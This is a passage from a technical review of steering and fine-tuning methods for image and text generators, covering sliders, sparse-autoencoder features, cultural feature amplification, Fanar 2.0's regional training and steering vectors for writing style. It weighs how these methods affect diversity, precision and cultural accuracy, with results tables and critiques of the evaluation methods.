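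Neither test shows that a user can get a particular artist's style. Each artist contributed only four of about 17,500 images, so FID would barely change if one style disappeared. Gandikota and colleagues say the sliders may not match individual artists. The method adds variety when the user names no style, but its effect on breadth is mostly unknown.

### Random settings and fixed settings

Sliders widen the output when their settings vary from image to image. Suppose each slider moves every image the same distance s in CLIP's space, and the sliders' directions are at right angles. With 3 of 32 sliders on at random, the variance they add is

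3s² − 32 · (3/32)² · s² ≈ 2.7s²

The first term is the average squared shift, and the second is the part of the shift that all images share. If the same three sliders stay on for every image, the whole shift is shared, so the added variance is zero and the images move without getting farther apart.

A fixed slider can also reduce variety, because many properties have a natural limit. Suppose the prompt "a garden" produces a watercolor one time in five and a photograph otherwise. A watercolor slider at full strength might turn every picture into a watercolor. Switching it on for only half the pictures would then give 60 percent watercolors and 40 percent photographs, a more even mix than the original.

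Gandikota and colleagues report no diversity score for a slider held at one setting, so we don't know how much this reduces diversity. Someone illustrating a children's book may want every page to look alike. But if a popular app left one slider on for everybody, its users' pictures would probably become more similar, even without preference tuning.

Random variation doesn't require trained sliders. *STRIDE* (2026) changes the internal features of one-step generators along their principal components during generation. Among methods that need no training and only a single pass, it had the best trade-off between diversity and quality on both generators tested. It adds variety automatically but doesn't give users a set of controls.

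### Why rare styles may get no slider

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, which depends on both how large a difference is and how common it is. If a share p of the images lies at distance d from the rest, that difference adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance.

Suppose half of 5,000 landscapes show daytime and half show night, with a distance of 0.3 between the two groups. The variance from this difference is 0.25 × 0.09, or about 0.023. If ten of the landscapes are ink-wash scrolls at a distance of 1 from the rest, the variance from that difference is only about 0.002. The difference between day and night therefore accounts for about 11 times as much variance, although the scrolls look far more distinctive. If the number of sliders is limited, there may not be one for the scrolls.

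An even rarer style may be missing from the sample. If the generator produces it once in 10,000 images, there is about a 61 percent chance that none of the 5,000 images will show it. Rarer subjects also seem to vary less. The fiftieth component for "person" varied about as much as the twentieth for "waterfalls". The team links this difference to how often each subject appears in the training data.

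The sliders can also miss a style because of CLIP. Gandikota and colleagues warn that it may not capture culturally specific or subtle artistic concepts. If CLIP can't distinguish two schools of miniature painting, d is close to zero and more images won't help. Other networks can replace CLIP. DINO-v2, an image-recognition network, did about as well overall, and the face-recognition model FaceNet produced finer controls for faces.

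A user who knows a tradition's name can partly avoid the problem by putting it in the prompt. With the prompt "a Madhubani painting", the whole sample should be attempts at that tradition, so the components describe variation within it. Sampling sliders at random also helps any style that gets one, because the fortieth slider is on as often as the first, even though the fortieth component accounts for much less of the original variation.

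### Restoring variety after distillation

To test whether sliders could restore what distillation had removed, the team trained 64 general-purpose sliders on images from SDXL-DMD itself. They generated the images from 8,000 captions, taken from a standard set of 30,000 and enriched by a language model. On the full set of captions, random sliders lowered FID from 15.52 to 12.12, closing about 89 percent of the gap to full SDXL, which scored 11.72. The images also fit their captions slightly better than before.

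Much of the missing range was therefore still in the distilled model, and richer prompts could bring it out. But FID also improves when images become more realistic, and because it compares whole collections, it doesn't measure how much images from the same prompt differ. The sample images do show more varied people and cars for the same prompt. Some test captions had also supplied training images, which may have helped a little.

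### Would the same method work after preference tuning?

Distillation and preference tuning can both make images more alike. A distilled model loses variety as it learns to copy its teacher, while the reward model used in preference tuning can penalize a style. If tuning has made a style very rare, it will also be rare among the 5,000 sampled images, and principal component analysis will rank it low. This could be a serious problem for a generator like the one Chen and colleagues studied, which lost three-quarters of its style coverage.

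Verbalized sampling recovered much of the variety that tuned language models no longer showed by default. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that the loss of diversity after post-training appears concentrated in certain layers, and that restoring selected layers from the pretrained model recovers diversity. If image generators are similar, sliders might reach styles that the tuned model no longer shows.

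No known study has tested this by running SliderSpace on the same generator before and after preference tuning. Gandikota and colleagues show sliders for FLUX Schnell, whose developers may have tuned it on preferences, but they give only sample images and have no untuned version for comparison.

*Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) offers a good design for such a test. It trains Concept Sliders on a base model and applies them to the distilled version, then does the reverse, to see whether both models represent concepts in the same way. Researchers could do the same with an untuned generator and its preference-tuned version. They could also find components in the untuned generator's images and train sliders for them on the tuned generator, much as Gandikota and colleagues did with SDXL and SDXL-DMD. The results may depend on how long the tuning lasts, since *Geometry-Aware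 Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that ordinary DPO narrows a generator's output further as training continues.

### Changing one object with one feature

Sparse autoencoders offer many more controls than SliderSpace. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 autoencoders on two fast generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, with 18,432 features in each. They tested whether a single feature could change one object in a picture without changing the rest.

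To find a feature for "red dress", D-Scope takes the 64 image patches that activate each feature most strongly and averages their embeddings from SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP. It then picks the feature whose average best matches the embedding of the text. Subtracting the embedding of "dress" from the text's embedding before matching gave stronger edits with every autoencoder tested, probably because "red dress" alone can match a feature for dresses instead of one for red.

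D-Scope then adds the feature's direction at every denoising step, but only to patches that show the chosen object. It sets the strength relative to the typical size of activations at that step. The prompt and starting noise stay the same.

Xu and colleagues tested 1,000 edits, such as making a wooden chair metal. They measured how much better the object's area matched the description, and how much the rest of the picture visibly changed. These are the results, multiplied by 1,000, for one of the better types of autoencoder:

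| Method | SANA-Sprint: gain | SANA-Sprint: change elsewhere | Nitro: gain | Nitro: change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 33.4 | 165.6 | 21.7 | 52.0 |
| Direction computed from an image of the desired result | 38.8 | 147.4 | 29.0 | 59.5 |
| New prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 | 36.4 | 289.6 |

A new prompt matched the description better than steering one feature did, but it changed the rest of the picture 2.4 times as much on SANA-Sprint and 5.6 times as much on Nitro. This comparison somewhat favors the feature, because only the feature's edit was confined to the object. Steering would still help an illustrator who wants to recolor a dress without redrawing the room. The advantage here is precision, and the experiment doesn't show that features can produce styles that prompts can't.

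The control is less exact than it may appear from the table. For each picture, the team tried ten strengths and reported the one with the largest gain as measured by SigLIP 2, the same model they had used to choose the feature. A user setting the strength by eye might get worse results. Edits applied only to the object also changed the background, presumably because later layers share information across the picture. Colors and textures were easier to change than shapes and states, such as whether an umbrella is open.

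### Turning down a whole style

Xu and colleagues also used single features to suppress art styles that the prompt had requested. They tested ten styles that their classifiers recognized reliably. On average, the requested style was no longer recognizable in 53.8 percent of SANA-Sprint's images and 44.0 percent of Nitro's, compared with 3.5 and 1.2 percent when they used a feature for a different style.

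The averages hide large differences:

| Style | Suppressed on SANA-Sprint | Suppressed on Nitro |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 100% | 52.5% |
| Mosaic | 100% | 32.5% |
| Ukiyo-e | 75% | 2.5% |
| Neon lines | 2.5% | 90% |
| Red and blue ink | 5% | 0% |

A feature that responds to a style therefore may not control it, and success on one generator is weak evidence of success on another. Shabalin and colleagues found that their anime feature changed a cartoon but not a person, and that turning features down in FLUX could remove only small details. Adjusting a single feature may therefore not be enough to weaken a generator's glossy default look.

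D-Scope also has a cutoff that can exclude rare styles. It never retrieves a feature that is active in fewer than 64 of 10,000 sample images (0.64 percent), which is close to the 1 percent rule for MusicGen. Only 41 percent of the features in the 30 autoencoders that the team used for steering met the cutoff. As with MusicGen, a researcher could recover the others by lowering it.

An autoencoder won't help with a style it never learned a feature for. One of Xu and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for 99.97 percent of the variance in the activations while using 1.5 percent of its features. An autoencoder with thousands of usable features probably has more room for uncommon styles than 64 sliders do, but low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that it learned them.

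### Editing the prompt's internal representation

In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) edit the generator's representation of the prompt and leave the image-making part unchanged. They trained an autoencoder on the output of T5, a text encoder that both Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use. To find a direction for laughing, they compare prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing" and keep the features that differ most. They combine the results from 100 such pairs and add the direction to the representation of a single word. If the prompt mentions a woman and a child, the user can make only the woman laugh, and choose how much.

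In a user study with 390 comparisons, people preferred SAEdit overall to Concept Sliders trained for Flux 71 percent of the time, and said it preserved the original image better just as often. SAEdit doesn't need a new adapter for each edit, but someone still has to describe the property in words, so it can't reveal unexpected styles as SliderSpace can. The main evaluation used pictures of people, so it provides little evidence about artistic styles.

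Its failures show how steering can reproduce the associations a generator has learned. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green made it look like a cartoon. Kamenetsky and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder can't separate concepts that the generator links. The same could happen with a style that the generator was trained on only with certain subjects.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on the combined output of Stable Diffusion 3.5's three text encoders and found the model much harder to steer than an older version. Many of the features also had no clear meaning. On the older version, steering lowered the images' similarity to the original prompt from 0.264 to 0.216. Adding the feature's label to the prompt raised the similarity only to 0.228, so the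 images had probably changed in ways the label didn't describe.

### Setting the level of a single property

Some users only want to adjust one familiar quality. *AttriCtrl* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives FLUX controls from 0 to 1 for brightness, detail, realism and safety. A small network turns the chosen number into extra input alongside the prompt, and the generator's weights stay frozen. In a study, ten participants chose AttriCtrl's images as the most natural progression from low to high 86 percent of the time, far more often than images made with prompts such as "with 30% brightness".

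The controls were much less accurate at matching exact levels. On average, the result missed the requested level by 0.21 for brightness, 0.25 for realism and 0.36 for detail. If the requested levels were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a system that ignored them and always produced 0.5 would miss by 0.25 on average. The controls therefore seem useful for raising or lowering an attribute, but not for setting it to a particular value. Raising realism also tended to add detail.

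AttriCtrl's definition of realism also limits what the slider can do. It measures realism by comparing an image with a description of a photograph and a description of a cartoon, illustration or painting. An oil painting, a woodblock print and a cartoon can all score near the same end of the scale, so lowering realism doesn't let the user choose among them. AttriCtrl also recommends that administrators set safety to the maximum and prevent ordinary users from changing it.

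## Restoring regional culture in generated images

Steering can bring more regional culture into generated pictures without retraining the generator. But in the clearest test so far, naming the culture in the prompt worked about as well as steering on one generator and much better on another. In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied generators that accept prompts in many languages. Prompts for a traditional building in Turkish or Portuguese often produced pictures with no local character. The team concluded that the generators had learned the local styles but rarely used them unless the prompt named a culture, so the researchers amplified a few internal features to bring those styles out.

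A second project has the same aim but retrains the generator. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes Qatar's national AI platform, whose image generator was trained on about 480,000 pictures selected for their Arab and Islamic content. The Fanar team thinks general-purpose generators often haven't learned the culture. Whether steering can help depends on which team is right, because amplifying a feature can't supply something the generator never learned.

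### Plain prompts and named cultures

Shi and colleagues built CultureBench, a set of 7,932 images from 15 language regions, each with one caption that names the culture and one that doesn't. The generator makes a picture from a caption in the local language. Two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classify the picture, without its caption, as one of the 15 regions or "unrecognisable". The recognition score is the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing would score about 6%.

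With plain captions, the multilingual generators AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion scored 23.1 and 21.7, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 25.1 and FLUX.1 Dev scored 14.8. When the captions named the culture, AltDiffusion rose to 44.4 and PEA-Diffusion to 35.6. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the cultural knowledge is present but only weakly activated.

The supplement to the conference version, *Where Culture Fades* (2026), shows that some of the caption pairs change more than the culture. In the Ukrainian pair, one caption mentions the bandura, a traditional instrument, and the other mentions a zither. In the Italian pair, pasta becomes noodles. Part of the gain therefore comes from naming the right object. But the plain Chinese caption still mentions classical pavilions with upturned eaves, which are already a strong hint of the culture.

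Even when the prompt named the culture, the judges failed to identify it in more than half of AltDiffusion's pictures and nearly two-thirds of PEA-Diffusion's. Some of those pictures may show objects that look much the same everywhere. In other cases, the generator may not know the local version, and weak activation would then be only part of the problem.

### Finding the features for each culture

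Shi and colleagues looked for the features in the text encoder, the part of the generator that reads the prompt. They first measured how strongly each layer connects the words for a culture to the noun they describe, using the layer's attention weights. The connection stood out most in layer 16 of PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 of AltDiffusion. (The method compares captions with and without a culture word, but the paper doesn't explain how it measures attention from a culture word in a caption that has none.)

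The team then trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on the attention patterns in that layer. For each culture, they scored every feature by multiplying two quantities:

score = share of samples in which the feature is active × its average strength when active

If a feature is active in 60 percent of the Chinese samples, with an average strength of 2 in those samples, its score is 1.2. This product equals the feature's average activation over all the samples, counting zeros. The team ranked the features by this score, removed those that also responded strongly to plain nouns, and kept the few that stood out. The selected features don't overlap across the six cultures the team illustrates.

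Unlike the filter that discarded rare musical features in MusicGen, this search examines each culture's samples separately, so a feature can score highly even if it is rare across the whole dataset. But someone must first choose the cultures and collect examples of each. CultureBench has no samples for Yoruba or Quechua, for example, so the search can't find features for either.

To check its choice of features, the team switched them off while the prompt named the culture. PEA-Diffusion's recognition score fell from 35.6 to 7.7, which is close to guessing. Switching off the same number of random features lowered it only to 33.0. AltDiffusion's score fell from 44.5 to 12.0 with the chosen features off, and to 42.5 with random features off.

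The chosen features clearly matter, but random features are a weak comparison. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive for any one prompt, so switching off a few at random should change little. Switching off equally active features that respond to something else, such as color, would be a better comparison. Shi and colleagues also report no quality scores for these pictures. If switching off the chosen features damaged the pictures in general, the judges would have had trouble recognizing any culture.

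### Amplifying features and training one layer

The first remedy multiplies the activation z of each selected feature:

z' = (1 + λ)z

In the main experiment, λ was 6, so each feature became seven times as strong. The autoencoder then turns the changed features back into attention patterns, and the generator continues as usual. Ordinary feature steering adds a direction however active the feature already is. This method multiplies the existing activation, so it can work only if the plain prompt already activates the features slightly. Its success therefore supports the idea that the knowledge was there but too weak to affect the picture.

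The second remedy adds a small trainable module to the same layer. If h is the layer's output, the module changes it to

h' = h + g(W₂σ(W₁h))

where W₁ and W₂ are small matrices that training adjusts, σ is a nonlinear function and g keeps the size of the correction stable. The generator draws a picture from the plain caption, and training adjusts the module to reduce the pixel-by-pixel difference from a reference picture in CultureBench. The rest of the generator stays frozen. This is training by imitation, not preference tuning.

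These are the recognition scores:

| | PEA-Diffusion | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain caption | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| Plain caption, features amplified | 33.9 | 30.1 |
| Plain caption, trained module | 36.6 | 32.7 |
| Caption that names the culture | 35.6 | 44.4 |

On PEA-Diffusion, the trained module did about as well as naming the culture in the prompt, and amplification came close. In a separate test of different strengths, amplification reached 35.9 at λ = 7 and fell to 32.6 at λ = 8. On AltDiffusion, naming the culture beat both methods by more than 11 points. Someone who knows what they want and can add "in a Thai style" to the prompt would therefore gain little from either method, and might get worse results.

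The remedies are more useful when the prompt doesn't name a culture. A Thai speaker who asks for a dress in Thai may reasonably expect a picture that fits local life without having to add the word "Thai". A developer could get much the same result by automatically adding the culture to the prompt, which needs no autoencoder. Shi and colleagues don't combine the two approaches, so it isn't known whether amplification would improve images from a prompt that already names the culture.

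The trained module also worked better than amplification on 100 new captions from outside CultureBench. It raised PEA-Diffusion's score from 15 to 35, while amplification raised it to 22. AltDiffusion's score rose from 15 to 32 with the module and to 20 with amplification. With so few captions, the gains from amplification could be due to chance.

Both remedies also need a rule for deciding which culture to show, and Shi and colleagues use the language of the prompt. Their form for human raters lists Portugal and Spain but not Brazil or Mexico, and has a single "Arab" category. A system built on these categories could give a user in São Paulo a Portuguese house. For Brazilians, that may be no better than a house with no local character, and the mistake could be harder to notice.

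### What the recognition score rewards

A generator can raise its recognition score by adding obvious national symbols. For example, one of the team's sample prompts asks for a metal box. Ordinary metal boxes look much the same in Warsaw and Lisbon, so a generator that drew them accurately would often get "unrecognisable" and lose the point, while one that painted folk patterns on every box would score higher. Realistic images would therefore score below the maximum, and no one has measured what they would score.

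Shi and colleagues were aware of this risk. Their definition of cultural consistency requires details to suit the context and appear about as often as they do in real life, and experts removed stereotyped images from CultureBench. But the experts screened the reference images, not the generated ones. The researchers also report that stronger amplification moves images toward "the prototypical features of the target culture", which could easily describe a stereotype.

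The evidence for the automatic judges' accuracy comes from a test with real photographs. Given four photographs, the judges picked the one that matched a cultural description 91.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.2 percent for 30 human experts. This task is easier than placing a generated picture in one of 15 regions, so the result doesn't show that the judges can do that. Generated pictures may also mix details from several cultures, and *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2026) found that such models become much less accurate when a picture contains distracting cultural cues.

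The study with human raters is better evidence that people notice the change. Fifty experts in cultural studies rated how well pictures fit a given culture on a scale from 1 to 5. The team apparently converted these ratings to a 100-point scale, on which the new method scored 77.6 and the next-best generator scored 60.4. However, the experts were rating how well each picture matched a named style, such as "the Japanese style", so a picture full of clichés could score very well. The paper also doesn't say whether the experts came from the cultures they judged.

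Shi and colleagues say that both remedies preserve diversity, but they give no figure for it in the paper or its supplements. They do report LPIPS, which measures how different two images look. Researchers often use LPIPS to measure variety by comparing several outputs for one prompt, but Shi and colleagues treat a lower score as better, so their scores measure closeness to a reference rather than variety.

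Amplification probably makes Thai jugs look more different from Polish ones. But it could also make Thai jugs look more like one another, and a Thai user would see only this second effect.

### Cultural items that generators don't know

Asking for culturally specific things by name tests more directly for missing knowledge. For *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) collected 300 such items, including foods, hats, festivals, bridges and well-known people, from 64 countries. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 Dev. For each item and generator, three nationals of the item's country compared the picture with four real photographs.

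The average similarity was 2.1 out of 5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.2 for FLUX.1 Dev and 2.4 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where 2 meant "slightly similar". These ratings are noisy. For example, one Norwegian gave full marks for cultural accuracy to a landscape that was supposed to show a traditional costume. But with 900 ratings per generator, a few careless answers can't explain averages this low.

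Given the prompt "banku", a Ghanaian food that Rege and colleagues class as a dumpling, an image generator produced a bank. Adding "from Ghana" produced a man. Adding that banku is a type of dumpling produced food, but a Ghanaian rater pointed out that it looked like a generic dumpling. Naming the culture did not help here, and the description helped only by replacing an unknown word with a familiar one. Amplifying a feature for Ghana would probably not have produced banku either.

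How often an item appears in the training data seems to explain part of the problem. The training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is public, so Rege and colleagues counted how often each item's name occurs in it. The rank correlation between this count and people's ratings of whether the picture showed the right item was 0.59 for food, 0.40 for celebrations, 0.34 for fashion and close to zero for art. Rege and colleagues suspect the correlation for art is so low because many of the artworks' names hardly occur at all, which leaves little variation to measure.

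FLUX.1 Dev scored almost the same for items from the Global North and the Global South, with average similarities of 2.19 and 2.13. North America scored much higher, at 2.61, but Europe scored 2.12, slightly below Africa and Asia. A generator can depict a Slovenian monument as poorly as a Ghanaian dish, so whether an item is Western is a poor guide to how well the model will depict it.

General improvements in image quality have done little to fix this. Judging from public votes on a website that compares generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 93 percent of the time, but its similarity rating was only 0.3 points higher. People who vote for the better-looking picture usually have no reason to check whether a Peruvian noodle dish has the right ingredients, so preference tuning on their votes would do little to teach a generator those ingredients. Some reward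 models also favor White subjects.

Rege and colleagues also found that more varied pictures of an item can be a sign that a generator depicts it poorly. They measured how much the pictures of an item varied as the prompt gave more information. For the two newer generators, items with more varied pictures tended to get lower similarity ratings, with rank correlations of about −0.3. The pictures of banku, for example, included a bank, a man and a dumpling, so they would score high on diversity. Someone who knows what a rare tradition looks like therefore needs to check any diversity score for it.

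On average, people did not find the pictures very stereotyped, rating them from 1.65 to 2.02 out of 5 depending on the generator and region. Ratings for the Global South fell from 2.02 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 1.82 with FLUX.1 Dev, while ratings for the Global North rose from 1.65 to 1.86. These pictures came from unmodified generators, so the ratings don't show that amplified pictures would be as free of stereotypes.

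### Training a generator on Arab and Islamic images

Abbas and colleagues divide the problem into knowledge and preference. Knowledge is the problem when a generator has seen too few pictures of a building, such as the Museum of Islamic Art in Doha, to draw it accurately. Preference is the problem when a generator can draw a woman in a hijab but rarely does so unless asked, because most women in its training data don't wear one. This second problem is close to what Shi and colleagues call weak activation.

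The division is useful because the two problems need different solutions. Training on more pictures of the museum would fix the first, but steering or choosing between bad drawings probably wouldn't. Prompting, feature steering or a change in the generator's defaults could fix the second.

To supply the knowledge, the team drew up a hierarchy of topics such as landmarks, clothing, ceremonies and daily life, and turned it into more than 23,000 search terms. Searches of Google Images and Flickr returned over 2 million pictures. The team limited the number of pictures per search term so that popular topics wouldn't crowd out rare but important ones. After removing poor, irrelevant and explicit images, they had about 480,000 captioned pictures.

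They could also search this collection for gaps. For example, when they listed the buildings in their pictures of Istanbul, they found that the famous Eyüp Sultan Mosque was missing, so they knew to collect pictures of it next. This method lets people add rare subjects on purpose.

The team then trained small adapters on FLUX Schnell, a fast version of FLUX, and left most of the original weights frozen. To test the result, they generated one picture for each of 1,000 prompts about Qatari, Arab and Islamic life. Gemini scored the pictures from 0 to 100:

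| Generator | Cultural compliance | Following instructions | Image quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | 78.9 | 72.7 | 90.5 | 78.3 |
| Fanar 1.0 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 80.7 | 75.8 |
| Fanar 2.0 | 85.5 | 78.4 | 93.5 | 83.8 |
| Qwen | 78.6 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 84.1 |
| ChatGPT | 85.2 | 96.9 | 95.9 | 92.6 |

Fanar 2.0 improved on FLUX Schnell in every category, so its regional training did not make it worse at following instructions or reduce image quality. ChatGPT had almost the same cultural score with no publicly known training for the region. *Fanar* (2025) described the first version's images as reflecting "Arab and Islamic preferences", but that version was built on an older generator and scored below the unmodified FLUX Schnell. A better general model can therefore help as much as cultural training on a weaker one.

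The scores depend heavily on how accurately Gemini rates the pictures. Abbas and colleagues report an error below 0.1 points, but they estimated it by having Gemini score the pictures repeatedly, which can't reveal consistent errors. Rege and colleagues found that an earlier version of Gemini tended to miss culturally specific details, especially for the Global South, and misidentified a Korean festival as Chinese. Its ratings had a rank correlation of only about 0.4 with people's similarity ratings. Fanar's developers also used this benchmark to guide choices across more than 60 training runs, which gave their generator an advantage over the others in the table.

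### What preference tuning contributed

The improvement in Fanar 2.0's image generator is good evidence for curated data, but almost no evidence that preference tuning can serve a group that general models neglect. The training that Fanar 2.0 describes in detail is imitation of captioned images. It also lists DPO as part of the generator's training, but it describes no pairs of preferred and rejected pictures and reports no result for DPO alone.

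The Fanar team built preference pairs for its language model starting from responses that users had flagged as problems. The team sorted these into themes such as family values, etiquette, religion and regional politics. For each theme, language models wrote a culturally suitable answer and an unsuitable one, with models that had no safety training writing some of the unsuitable answers. Other language models then scored both answers, and the team kept a pair only if the scores differed by at least one point.

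This process avoids one cause of majority bias, since the pairs don't come from a worldwide pool of raters in which Arab users would be a small minority. In principle, similar pairs could train an image generator to produce an accurate majlis, a traditional sitting room, rather than a generic living room. But the models that scored Fanar's text came from companies such as Google, Alibaba and Meta, so people from the region had less direct control over the final choice than the project's goals might suggest.

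Abbas and colleagues give no separate results for these pairs either. The new version of the language model scored 82.7 on a test of Arab culture, up from 79.7, but it is also three times as large and had different training data.

### Who chose the Arab and Islamic defaults

Fanar moves decisions about culture from foreign companies to an institute in Qatar, with sponsorship from the country's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. This benefits many users, because people in Doha are more likely than developers in California to notice that a coffee pot or a headscarf is wrong. Fanar's developers also used prompts from its users to plan their search terms, and volunteers from several Arab countries tested the platform.

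More than 400 million people speak Arabic, and they don't all share Qatari customs. Abbas and colleagues count it as a success that prompts about people in Arab settings now more reliably produce images of men in a thobe and ghutra, the long robe and headscarf typical of the Gulf. A man in Tunis or Beirut is much less likely to dress that way. For him, the new default may replace one foreign look with another. Preference tuning on choices pooled from the whole region could likewise underrepresent its minorities.

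The scoring adds to this pressure. "Cultural compliance" combines whether clothing is correct and modest, whether Islamic details are accurate, and whether the picture fits Arab culture more broadly. The clothing criterion is partly a moral standard, and Arabs disagree about it. For example, one of the team's prompts asks for a stylish woman at a rooftop café in Beirut. A picture of her with bare shoulders could be true to Beirut and still lose points for modesty.

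Fanar also rewrites users' prompts before generating a picture, partly to enforce what the developers call "culturally aligned constraints". This can help someone who types only "a wedding" and expects a local one. It is harder to defend if it changes an explicit request, such as a Lebanese Christian's request for a bride in a sleeveless dress. Abbas and colleagues don't test how the system handles requests that depart from its defaults, so it isn't clear whether users can override them.

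The benchmark also used only one picture per prompt, so it can't show whether Fanar's pictures of "a man drinking tea" include Moroccans, Sudanese and Iraqis or the same man in a thobe each time. Ratings from people in different Arab countries would help settle this, but the report has none.

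## How well steering controls the style of text

Steering can make a language model write formally or in bullet points, but it is unreliable for styles such as rhyme, and it works less well when a user wants several styles at once. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested steering vectors for 36 writing traits on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Combining two traits lowered the average expression of each by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the method.

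### One trait at a time

The traits come from PLUME, a benchmark of imaginary users who each want summaries or emails written in a particular way. One user wants movie reviews summarized as a stream of consciousness, with imagery, onomatopoeia and the style of an old radio broadcast.

To build a vector, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write everyday questions, along with instructions to use or avoid a trait. The model to be steered answered the questions under both kinds of instruction, and GPT-4.1-mini removed answers that didn't follow the instruction. The vector was the usual difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers.

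GPT-4.1-mini also scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. For each trait, the team tried two layers and a range of strengths, then kept the setting that expressed the trait most strongly among those with an average coherence score of at least 75.

On both models, the ten most successful traits included formal tone, informal tone, bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions and words in capitals. The ten least successful on both included rhyme, screenplays, tweets, third-person narration, question-and-answer structure and conditional sentences. Results for some traits depended on the model, with emojis working well on Qwen and onomatopoeia on Llama. These are best-case results, because the team tuned and tested each vector on the same kind of prompt with the same judge.

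A likely reason for the pattern is that a steering vector pushes the model in the same way at every word. That suits a formal tone, which affects every sentence, better than rhyme, which matters mostly at the end of a line. Subbiah and colleagues also note that the successful traits tend to match what language models already do. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to steer models toward unusual styles, although tweets and third-person narration are common.

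The vectors' effects also differed on PLUME's own summaries and emails. Second-person narration and headers were much weaker on both models, while tweet style was stronger. GPT-4o judged these texts on a different scale, which may explain some of the change. Still, a writer probably couldn't rely on one steering strength for every kind of text.

### Several traits at once

Writers usually want several qualities at once. A children's story, for example, might need short sentences, similes and a narrator who addresses the reader as "you". Combining traits also matters for variety. SliderSpace made images more diverse by switching on three random sliders at a time. If writing traits combined as well as those sliders, 36 traits would allow 7,140 sets of three.

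Subbiah and colleagues tried four ways of combining vectors. One adds both vectors at full strength, after removing any part of the second that points along the first. Another adds each at a different layer. The third averages the two tuned vectors, which halves the strength of each. The last rescales the vectors to equal length before averaging:

x' = x + (α/n) · (v₁/‖v₁‖ + … + vₙ/‖vₙ‖)

Here n is the number of traits and α is one strength shared by all of them. On its own, the average trait scored about 76 on Qwen and 72 on Llama. With two traits together, the results were:

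| Method | Qwen: fall in expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: fall in expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both added, overlap removed | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Added at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

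Only the equal-length average kept coherence above 75, and even then one trait tended to dominate. With the layer-20 version on Qwen, one trait averaged 63 and the other 50.

The team then combined up to four traits on the PLUME tasks. With four, most methods scored zero or below on expression, where a negative score means the text went against the user's preferences on balance. The equal-length average stayed coherent, and its coherence rose as the team added traits.

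Some of the lost expression comes from dividing a fixed steering strength among more traits. Subbiah and colleagues set α at twice the length of a typical vector, so each of two traits gets a push of typical length, but each of four gets only half that. If the vectors are at right angles, the total push is also about 29 percent weaker with four traits than with two. The team suggests raising α as the number of traits grows, but the methods that kept each vector near full strength produced incoherent text, so a larger α may strengthen the traits only by making the text less coherent.

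*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports that combining more of the top-ranked autoencoder features for a single property stops helping after a point and can make steering worse, because some of them have little effect or the opposite effect.

### Can autoencoder features compete with prompting?

Subbiah and colleagues did not compare steering with simply asking the model for a trait. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, did, using 500 concepts and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. A language model marked each response from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of these marks, a, b and c:

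3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so fluent text that leaves out the concept scores zero.

Prompting averaged 0.894, vectors built from average differences 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. Stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the autoencoders' poor result to the features' machine-written labels, which often describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Choosing the feature that best detected each concept in example texts didn't improve steering.

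Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation. Some features mainly respond to what the model reads, while others mainly affect what it writes, and few do both. They propose an output score to find the second kind:

1. Pass the feature's direction through the model's final layer to find the 20 words or word fragments that it promotes most.
2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature.
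3. Find which of the 20 the model now ranks highest as the next word.

The score is approximately

(1 − r/V) · p

where r is that word's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the word's probability. A word near the top of the ranking with a probability of 0.8 gives a score of about 0.8.

One feature responded strongly to the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect on the topic, and amplifying it further made the model repeat "school". A feature for hair had an output score of 0.81, and the model steered with it wrote about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

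Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on the larger Gemma model, using only features with high output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Trained adapter (LoRA) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Direction trained for steering (ReFT-r1) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
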